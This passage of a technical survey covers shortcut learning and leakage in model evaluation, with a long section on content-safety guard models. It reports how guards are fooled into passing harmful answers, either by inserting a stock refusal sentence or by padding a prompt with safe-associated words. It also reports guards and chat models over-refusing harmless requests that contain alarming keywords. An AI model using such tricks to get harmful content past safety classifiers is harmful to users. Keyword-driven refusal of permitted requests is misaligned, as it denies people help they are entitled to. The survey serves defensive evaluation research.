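The remaining check compares the model's score on a random split with its score on a split that keeps each patient, author or source in either the training or the test data. A much lower score on the grouped split suggests that the model was recognising the group. Das and colleagues found that their bag-of-words model scored 0.914 on a set of book extracts and 0.803 when no author appeared in both training and test data. Recognising authors thus explained part of the first score, but the model could still use some other difference between the two sets of books.

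A score can also fall for reasons other than leakage. Galal rebuilt the network data without the spelling flaw and held out one device at a time. A random forest's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on attacks and on normal traffic, fell from 0.999 to 0.508 when the held-out device controlled equipment. It stayed at 0.988 or higher when the held-out device was a soil moisture, water level or pH sensor. The training data contained no normal traffic from a device like the controller, which alone may explain the fall. Some researchers object to splitting by person because a small training set may similarly contain nobody like the people in the test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of this problem, but it could not explain the high scores with shuffled labels. They recommend collecting data from more people.

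Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, combined several of these checks to audit a chest X-ray benchmark of 29,083 images from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight diagnoses. Each image came with eleven values from the patient's record, such as age, heart rate and haemoglobin. There were only 9,821 distinct combinations of these values. Each patient had the same combination on all their images, and few patients shared one, so the combination could identify most patients.

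To test whether this mattered, Bui and colleagues built a lookup table that found a training image with the same eleven values and copied its labels. They scored it by F2, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall:

| Method | F2, images split at random | F2, patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Best model using the eleven values | 0.791 | 0.280 |
| Lookup table | 0.788 | 0.286 |
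| Calling every case positive | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The lookup table encodes nothing about disease, yet it nearly matched the best model. When no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, neither did meaningfully better than calling every case positive. The split also changed which kind of model scored best. Large tree ensembles, which can memorise exact combinations of values, scored up to 0.793 on the random split, while logistic regression scored 0.313. With patients kept apart, logistic regression was slightly ahead.

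Tracing the labels explained why copying worked so well. The labels came from a keyword search of the billing codes for one of each patient's hospital stays, and were then applied to all of that patient's images. Only 36% of the images had labels from the stay when they were taken. The keywords were also crude. Of the patients labelled with tuberculosis, 11% had a code for the disease itself, while the rest had codes for things such as a skin-test reaction or a past infection.

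Bui and colleagues then applied the same keywords to each image's own stay. On the random split, the best model's score fell from 0.791 to 0.421. Calling every case positive would score 0.291, so the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over that baseline. With labels taken from each image's report instead, the random split scored only 0.021 higher than a split with no patient in both the training and test data. Those labels covered different diagnoses, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that patient overlap inflates scores mainly when a patient's images also share labels.

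Separating patients between the training and test sets does not prevent leakage if a model has already seen the test patients in earlier training. RAD-DINO, one of the image models in the audit, was originally trained on 96.6% of these X-rays, without labels. Bui and colleagues could not determine how much this improved its results.

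## Testing a trained model for shortcuts

A cue in the data makes a shortcut possible, but models trained on that data may differ widely in how much they depend on the cue. An evaluator therefore has to test the trained model itself. This can be done by editing the cue, running the model on data from a new source, tracing its decisions back to the input, or looking for the cue in its activations.

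### Changing only the suspected feature

A counterfactual test uses counterfactual pairs, in which two examples differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise alike. The evaluator runs the model on both and counts how often its verdict changes. *Belief-Sim* (2026) calls this share the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs with different verdicts / all pairs

It also reports the average change in the model's probability, which can reveal an influence too weak to change a verdict.

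Suppose a guard model flags 200 requests that contain a stock phrase. When the evaluator deletes the phrase, the model lets 60 through, a flip rate of 30%. Some of those verdicts might have changed after any deletion, so the evaluator also needs a control edit. Deleting a different phrase of the same length from each request changes 10 verdicts, or 5%. The difference of 25 percentage points is the evidence for a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues used such a control when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the side markers.

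A model can use a cue and still have a low flip rate. In the earlier worked example with two intended features, the rule gives the cue weight in every request, but the cue decides the verdict only when those features disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of requests. Reversing the cue therefore changes 18% of verdicts.

Evaluators can also add the cue to examples that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a cue to images that a model had not assigned to the cue's class and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. They treated a model as dependent on the cue if this share was above 0.85, and as independent if it was below 0.1.

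*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used ten cues from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A different language model rewrote each example to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and another checked the result. BERT used nine of the cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model uses a cue.

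The main weakness of these tests is that an edit can change more than the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that the original label was still correct for 94. A perfect classifier should change its verdict on the other six. Their method also removed several cues at once when they occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

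Negative results need similar care. On film reviews, none of the 13 testable word cues had a significant effect. This does not show that the classifier ignores vocabulary, because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment and so may have left other words that expressed the same opinion.

Automatic checks can reject the crudest edits. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) discards a rewrite whose word count is outside 0.75 to 1.30 times the original, and allows the editing model to declare an edit impossible. *DynaCF* (2026) tests whether reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, favour long answers. It shortens only answers that are much longer than their rivals, and records a sensitivity of zero if no valid edit exists. That is reasonable for adjusting training weights, which is DynaCF's purpose, but an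 audit that did the same would count untested examples as passes.

### Holding out a source

Held-out-source evaluation can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to name the cue. With six collections of prompts, the evaluator trains on five, tests on the sixth, and repeats until each collection has been the test set once. The evaluator then compares the average score with the score from ordinary cross-validation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that one malicious-prompt detector's AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out sources.

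As with the X-ray models, a drop in score on data from a new source can have causes other than shortcuts. A steady score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the new source may contain the same cue.

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, demonstrated this with detectors of synthetic speech. They altered the recordings of only one class, for example by compressing all the genuine voices as MP3 files. In some tests they altered the same class as in training, and in others the opposite class. Their simplest detector had an error rate of 7.9% on unaltered recordings. With the alterations, its error rates were:

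| Alteration | Same class altered in training and test | Opposite class altered in test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0% | 98–100% |
| Silencing the gaps between words | 0.6–2.4% | 82–91% |
| Changing the loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

If a second laboratory also compressed only its genuine recordings, the detector would look perfect on data from both. Ravuru and Srivastava raise the same problem for methods that find shortcuts by comparing datasets. These methods assume that at least one dataset lacks the cue, which is rarely true when the datasets share an annotation procedure.

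A partial remedy is to control known cues within the new source too. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, recommends testing on another dataset and checking that text length does not explain the accuracy. Each held-out source should also contain both classes. The evaluator cannot compute AUROC for a source that contains only harmful prompts, because there are no harmless prompts to rank them against.

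### Tracing a decision to its input

Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its contribution to a decision. For an image, these numbers form a heatmap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for a class, f(x), and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it. Each pixel p ends up with a relevance R_p, and these add up to the score:

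Σ R_p = f(x)

Heatmaps can show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. In one test, two classifiers both recognised horses well in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmaps for the other, an older kind of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

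The researchers confirmed the shortcut with counterfactual edits. Removing the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

A success like this doesn't show how many shortcuts such methods miss. Measuring that requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, so Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that Filippova and Ebert describe, in which the order of two planted words reveals a film review's label. They scored each attribution method by its precision, the share of planted words among the two highest-ranked words, averaged over reviews. A method that always finds only one of the two planted words scores 0.5.

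They compared four kinds of method. The simplest measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's internal representation (the size of the gradient). Another multiplies the gradient by that representation. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, and LIME hides random words and fits a simple model to the results. The table uses some of the better settings for the last two:

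| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM, an older kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The best word-highlighting method for one model was the worst for the other. The precision of integrated gradients on BERT ranged from 0.10 to 0.71 depending on the settings. An evaluator should therefore plant a shortcut in a copy of the model under test and check that the chosen method finds it. Even then, if a shortcut depends on the order of two words, highlighting both does not reveal that the order matters. Highlights are also poorly suited to cues not located in particular words, such as the overlap between two sentences.

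Heatmaps can also give false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues trained some image classifiers to depend on a planted text tag and others not to. They then tested both kinds on images with the tag and measured how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 is identical, heatmaps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for dog-breed classifiers that used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that did not. A bright patch over a tag is therefore a reason to edit the tag and test again, but it does not prove that the model relies on the tag.

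### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe can test whether a model's activations contain information about a possible shortcut, as with the blood-cell models. But a probe is also a trained classifier, so its accuracy depends partly on what it learns during its own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

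| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate at the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model.

Other researchers dispute how well control tasks work. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets a single label in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

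Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Probes on these models could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as probes on models trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the models started with. In similar models without those embeddings, probe accuracy fell to 60–63%, where chance was 50%.

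To test whether a model uses a feature, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from the activations. If a probe reads the feature along a direction w, subtracting the part of the activations h that lies along w hides it from that probe:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

They trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still identify words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracies are in percent:

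| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT, before | BERT, feature removed | BERT, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92 | 264 | 94 | 62 | 90 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 36 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Grammatical role | 76 | 738 | 94 | 7 | 12 |

BERT depended on part of speech. It did not use the start of a phrase at this stage, although a probe could detect it with 85% accuracy. Removing grammatical role (last row) almost destroyed BERT's performance, but so did the control, which removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions at random. The drop therefore does not by itself show that BERT depended on grammatical role.

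Removing a feature can also remove information that correlates with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the feature back explicitly and retraining the final step. This restored performance for part of speech but not fully for grammatical role. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes erasure methods intended to preserve more unrelated information.

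In activation patching, the evaluator copies activations from an input that has the feature into the model's processing of one that lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas removing the information tests whether the model needs it.

Failing to find a feature doesn't prove it is absent either. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors on the activations of chest X-ray models. Linear probes found the patient's sex but not race, while some other detectors flagged both. However, three of the 13 also flagged every synthetic dataset with no shortcut in it. Only three or four of the other ten flagged race in the larger X-ray collection, so the evidence that the models encode race is moderate.

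### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Some features are difficult to edit or remove cleanly. Age affects much of a chest X-ray and is also a risk factor for many diseases, so a model's use of age may be justified. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore trained many versions of a model that encoded age to different degrees and checked whether gaps in performance between younger and older patients changed with the degree of encoding.

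The main model was trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A second output predicted age from the same internal features. During training, this output's gradient was multiplied by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one made them encode it more weakly. Training with 25 factors and five random starts for each produced 125 models.

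To measure how strongly each model encoded age, they froze its features and trained a linear predictor on them. The predictor's average error could range from about 6.4 years, which a dedicated age model achieved, to 13.6 years, the error from always guessing the average age. They measured the performance gap by how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. The sign of a shortcut is a negative correlation, where the gap tends to shrink as the age error grows.

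The researchers repeated the experiment after dropping some patients to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion:

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The test result changed with the strength of the planted bias, as it should. Average AUROC did not reveal the bias, since it was highest on the biased data (0.901, against 0.882 on the original). The amount of age information alone was also a poor guide to shortcut learning. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

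Brown and colleagues also found that a model for detecting enlarged hearts depended on race. In the data for a skin model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model's performance on acne varied strongly with age. The correlation was −0.177 with a p-value of 0.075, so they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. That conclusion is weak, because they counted the effusion model as using a shortcut when its correlation was only slightly stronger.

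The method has other limits. It requires each patient's age or race, and it tests a training procedure rather than a single trained model. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly, as an effect that worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. In the original effusion data, weakening the age information also lowered overall performance, so some of the change in the gaps could come from the models getting worse in general. The researchers limited this problem by excluding models with an AUROC below 0.8.

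### When nobody knows the shortcut

Most of these experiments began with a suspect. Without one, the tests offer much less:

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What it can establish about an unknown shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out source | Several sources that do not share the cue | Performance depends on the source, for some unidentified reason |
| Attribution | Someone who recognises a suspicious highlight | Where to look, if the cue has a visible location |
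| Counterfactual edit | A candidate feature | Nothing until someone proposes the right candidate |
| Probe or removal | Examples labelled for the feature | Nothing about features without labels |

People are not good at recognising suspicious highlights. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the researchers did not mention that a cue might have been planted, participants gave classifiers that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 3 with each of three explanation methods and 4 with no explanation. When the researchers did mention it, the median fell below 3 with only one method, which measures dependence on a concept that the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

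Software can make the search more systematic. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to group similar heatmaps, then examined the groups. They found the horse tags again, as well as a shortcut they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. Their neural network needed square images, so software padded the borders of the others. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it.

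Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for candidate shortcuts. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes cues, each written as a short computer program. The researchers check whether each cue correlates with the label, then test it with edits. On a dataset of toxic comments, the proposed cues included mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had recorded. The method can only find shortcuts that a simple rule about the text can express, so it would miss one such as a general writing style.

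*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches a model's activations for shortcuts without specifying a feature in advance. It collects examples from different classes that the model puts in the same class, then looks for directions that the examples share and that are enough to produce that classification. Someone still has to interpret these directions. Some may reflect a real resemblance, such as that between a harmful and a harmless question about poison.

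A perfect shortcut can escape both of these automated searches. Zheng and colleagues need examples that the model misclassifies, and Ravuru and Srivastava keep a cue only if some examples that contain it have a different label. The spam filter that relied on a mail server made no mistakes on its test set, and all the mail from that server was spam, so it would have given them neither kind of example. Testing the filter on mail collected elsewhere would have exposed the problem.

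## Refusals and keywords as cues in content safety classifiers

WildGuardMix is one of the main public training sets for guard models. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless", so refusal is a perfect shortcut to that label. Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search would miss this kind of cue.

### How refusals come to mark harmless answers

Developers training a guard to judge a chatbot's answers need both harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts, and they often take the two kinds from different language models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmless answers tend to come from models with safety training and the harmful ones from models without it. A safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful prompt, so the harmless class contains many refusals.

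WildGuardMix shows the same pattern for a slightly different reason. Rao, Han and colleagues built the dataset for *WildGuard* (2024), to train a classifier of the same name that detects refusals as well as harm. They gave their synthetic prompts to several models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and they re-sorted those that did not match the instruction.

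Feng and colleagues counted the labels in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training set of a guard called GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict:

| Answers to harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |

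A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would be right for 89% of WildGuardMix answers and 93% of GR-Train answers.

The rule is sensible for an answer that only refuses, but it fails when an answer contains a refusal and gives dangerous help anyway. The table doesn't show how often that happens in the training data, because the labels describe whole answers, and an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies may be labeled as compliance. Rao and colleagues also deliberately added compliant answers with caveats and warnings, so WildGuard was probably trained on some mixed answers.

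### Adding a refusal to a harmful answer

To test whether guards use the cue, Feng and colleagues built counterfactual pairs from 282 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set by inserting a short refusal into each answer and changing nothing else. The harmful content remained, so the correct verdict was still "harmful".

They tried three common refusals on each answer and counted a failure if at least one of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that refuse nothing, such as an unrelated fact. The table gives the results for nine guards from six families, with the sentence at the start of the answer. All figures are percentages of the harmful answers:

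| Guard | Training data | Caught before the change | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.09 | 4.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.38 | 4.26 |
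| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6 | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2 | 6.03 | 3.90 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

The 37.72% figure understates the effect on WildGuard, because a refusal can only change the verdict on a harmful answer that WildGuard had flagged. WildGuard initially flagged 67.4% of the harmful answers, and the refusals reversed 56% of those verdicts. For the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals changed the verdict only about two percentage points more often than the controls did. This difference amounts to about six answers, which is weak evidence of a shortcut.

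A refusal can change a classifier's verdict wherever it appears in the answer. On WildGuard's own test set, the effect on WildGuard halved when the refusal came in the middle or at the end instead of the start. On the test set of Aegis2, another safety dataset, the effect was between 55% and 59% in all three positions. The smaller Llama Guard 3 was most affected by a refusal at the end, which changed 39% of its verdicts on the Aegis2 test set. Feng and colleagues report controls only for the start of the answer, so some of the changes in the other two positions may come from adding any sentence, not specifically a refusal.

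WildGuard also responded more strongly to fuller refusals. A fragment that expressed no refusal changed no verdicts, the barest refusal changed 4.6%, and complete sentences changed 21% to 38%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the guard responds to the meaning of the refusal rather than to single words. Familiar wording seems to matter too. Their main refusals were among the most frequent in WildGuardMix, and two other complete refusals changed only 7% and 15% of verdicts.

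Many answers with an inserted refusal passed as harmless even though the guard still classed them as compliant, so the guards were not simply mistaking the whole answer for a refusal. This can be checked for the five of the nine guards that also report whether an answer is a refusal. Among the cases where an inserted refusal changed the verdict on harm, it also changed the verdict on refusal in 66% for the smaller GuardReasoner but only 19% for the larger Qwen3Guard.

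Such a guard can let a harmful answer reach a user and can distort any benchmark that uses it as a grader. Feng and colleagues reduced the effect by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components.

### Evidence that the training data are the cause

The differences between guards are consistent with the explanation based on their training data. Refusals changed the verdicts of the three guards trained on the audited datasets at least 10 percentage points more often than the controls did. The gap was at most 1.4 points for the two guards based on Aegis2, whose makers added harmless answers that refuse in more varied ways.

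This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because nobody trained the same guard on two versions of the same data. The five guards also differ in base model, size, labelling method and output format, any of which could affect how they respond to a refusal. Size appears to matter on its own, since the smaller guard was more vulnerable on average, by 6 to 7.5 points, in each of the three families with two sizes. This agrees with the comparison of Tülu 3 models but not with Sagawa and colleagues' results for images.

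It is also unclear how Aegis2 would protect a guard from this shortcut. *Aegis2.0* (2025) explains that its refusals are also labeled "safe", so adding them does not by itself break the link between refusing and being harmless. The paper includes a version of its guard trained without the added refusals, but tests it only on ordinary examples. A direct test would be to train a guard with and without harmful answers that contain refusals, then compare how the two versions respond to refusal wording.

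### When the prompt decides the verdict on the answer

A guard model's verdict on an answer can also depend on the preceding prompt. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and, separately, with an unsafe one. The share of answers flagged as unsafe was higher with the unsafe prompt, by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3.

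Some dependence on the prompt is legitimate, since whether an answer like "yes, that would work" is harmful depends on the question. But classifications hardly changed for Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. Much of the prompt's effect on the other guards therefore seems avoidable.

### Words that predict the label

Guards that judge prompts can learn cues from individual words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such words with a measure called local mutual information. For a word w and a label y it is:

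LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among occurrences of the word than in the data overall. The first factor, the share of the data in which the word and the label occur together, gives more weight to frequent words.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 words, half of them in safe prompts. "How" appears 200 times, 180 of them in safe prompts, so its score for the safe label is 0.018 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.0106. A rare word that appears four times, always in safe prompts, scores 0.0004 × ln 2 = 0.0003. The rare word predicts the label better when it occurs, but a classifier can use "how" on many more prompts.

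The five items with the highest scores for the safe label in WildGuard's training data were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts tended to be questions, while harmful ones tended to be instructions beginning with words such as "Write" or "Create".

Training data meant to prevent a different shortcut may be part of why the guard treats questions as harmless. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that the guard would not react to alarming words alone. Tasawong and colleagues quote an example from the training data: "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" If most of these prompts are questions, a guard can classify them correctly just by recognising that they are questions.

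To test whether guards use such words, Tasawong and colleagues added up to 100 words associated with the safe label to each of 683 harmful prompts. The number of prompts wrongly accepted rose from about 40 to 135 for NemoGuard and from about 5 to 20 for WildGuard. They also strung together words associated with harm, and both guards flagged these strings more often as they grew longer. Feng and colleagues object that adding many words can change what a prompt means or add real evidence of harm, so this test is harder to interpret than inserting one sentence.

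### Keywords across six test sets

Tasawong and colleagues compared WildGuard's accuracy on six datasets with the words in those datasets. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. In WildGuard's training data, words associated with the safe label made up 33% of the harmless prompts.

| Test set | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Recall | Precision |
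|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

Precision was highest on the two sets whose harmless prompts most resemble the training data. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard wrongly flags safe prompts when they lack the expected words.

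The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because precision also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, puts that share at roughly 7% for ToxicChat. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. With those proportions, WildGuard's scores imply that it flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and about 1% of those in XSTest. It still did worse on ToxicChat, but this gap is far smaller than the one between its precision scores of 57% and 98%.

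XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard does more than match keywords. Safe-associated words are more common in the benchmark's harmful prompts than in its harmless ones (36% against 29%), and harm-associated words are about equally rare in both. A keyword detector would miss most of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them. Keywords influence WildGuard's verdicts but don't determine them, which is similar to what Tsatsos found for probes on the same prompts.

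Some of the influence that keywords have on safety classifiers is useful. Tasawong and colleagues estimated this influence in WildGuard by shuffling the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted the estimate from the classifier's output. Fully removing the effect of harm-associated words this way raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, because some correct verdicts had depended on those words.

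### Harmless requests with alarming words

For users, the most visible result of keyword bias is a refusal to help with something harmless. Lek and colleagues measured this for 13 guards on PHTest, a collection of prompts that sound harmful, such as one about killing a mosquito. They kept only those that annotators had judged harmless and not merely controversial, so every flag is a false alarm. The table compares ten of the guards, with their average F1 on six other datasets as a measure of general accuracy:

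| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 31.9% | 80.0 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

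LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, a generative classifier of the kind Li and colleagues studied. The older guards with an F1 above 80 flagged about a fifth or more of the harmless prompts. ShieldGemma 27B raised hardly any false alarms, but its F1 shows that it also missed much of the harmful content at the standard threshold. A different threshold would change both its F1 and its false alarm rate. Qwen3Guard was running in its strict mode.

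WildGuard flagged 23% of these prompts but only about 1% of the harmless ones in XSTest, a similar test. The most likely reason is that Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's training prompts on XSTest's categories. A low false alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a guard trained on WildGuardMix rarely flags harmless prompts in general. This applies to the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

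A classifier may flag a harmless prompt containing an alarming word for some other reason, so varying the number of such words gives better evidence of their effect. Lek and colleagues used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a model's instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8%, 5.3% and 10.6% of them respectively. The share flagged by Qwen3Guard rose from none to 3.5%, though 3.5% was only four prompts.

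Detectors that read images as well as text also flag harmless inputs that contain safety-related wording. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested several detectors on 218 harmless image-question pairs whose questions used such wording. The best detector, the paper's own, still flagged 18% of the pairs.

Published false alarm rates can also be too high, because some prompts labelled safe are debatable. In *GLiGuard* (2026), many false alarms came from figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down", but a notable portion came from prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft that the benchmark counted as safe. The guard's developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but their examples are plausible. PHTest's separate category for controversial prompts is a sensible precaution against this problem.

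Chat models can learn to refuse by keyword too. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model during safety training with reinforcement learning. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward for safe behaviour was already close to its maximum, but the model increasingly refused harmless requests. After that, the training signal became very weak, so it could do little to correct these refusals. Liu and colleagues interpret this as gradient starvation. The training curves are consistent with that interpretation but do not rule out other explanations.

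### Identity terms and dialect

Researchers had found the same kind of error in toxicity detectors, which screened online comments before language models took over much of that work. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues described classifiers that flagged comments merely for mentioning a group of people. Abusive comments often name the groups they target, so those groups' names predict the toxic label. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that features of African American English correlated with hate speech labels, so a classifier could learn to treat the dialect as a sign of hate speech.

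Commercial services still had these problems years later. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of them, including services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too many replies that argued against hate. They also missed hate speech that contained no slurs or group names. A classifier that gives too much weight to slurs and group names would be expected to make both errors.

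Language models have not solved the problem of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to show pride or familiarity. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. No system's verdicts reliably matched the community members' judgments, and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage. Giving the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their verdicts.

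Shortcuts don't explain all of that disagreement. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a post often contains no evidence of who wrote it. A classifier given only the text may lack the information to tell the two uses apart, however well it interprets the words.

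## How a prompt's source dataset gives away its label

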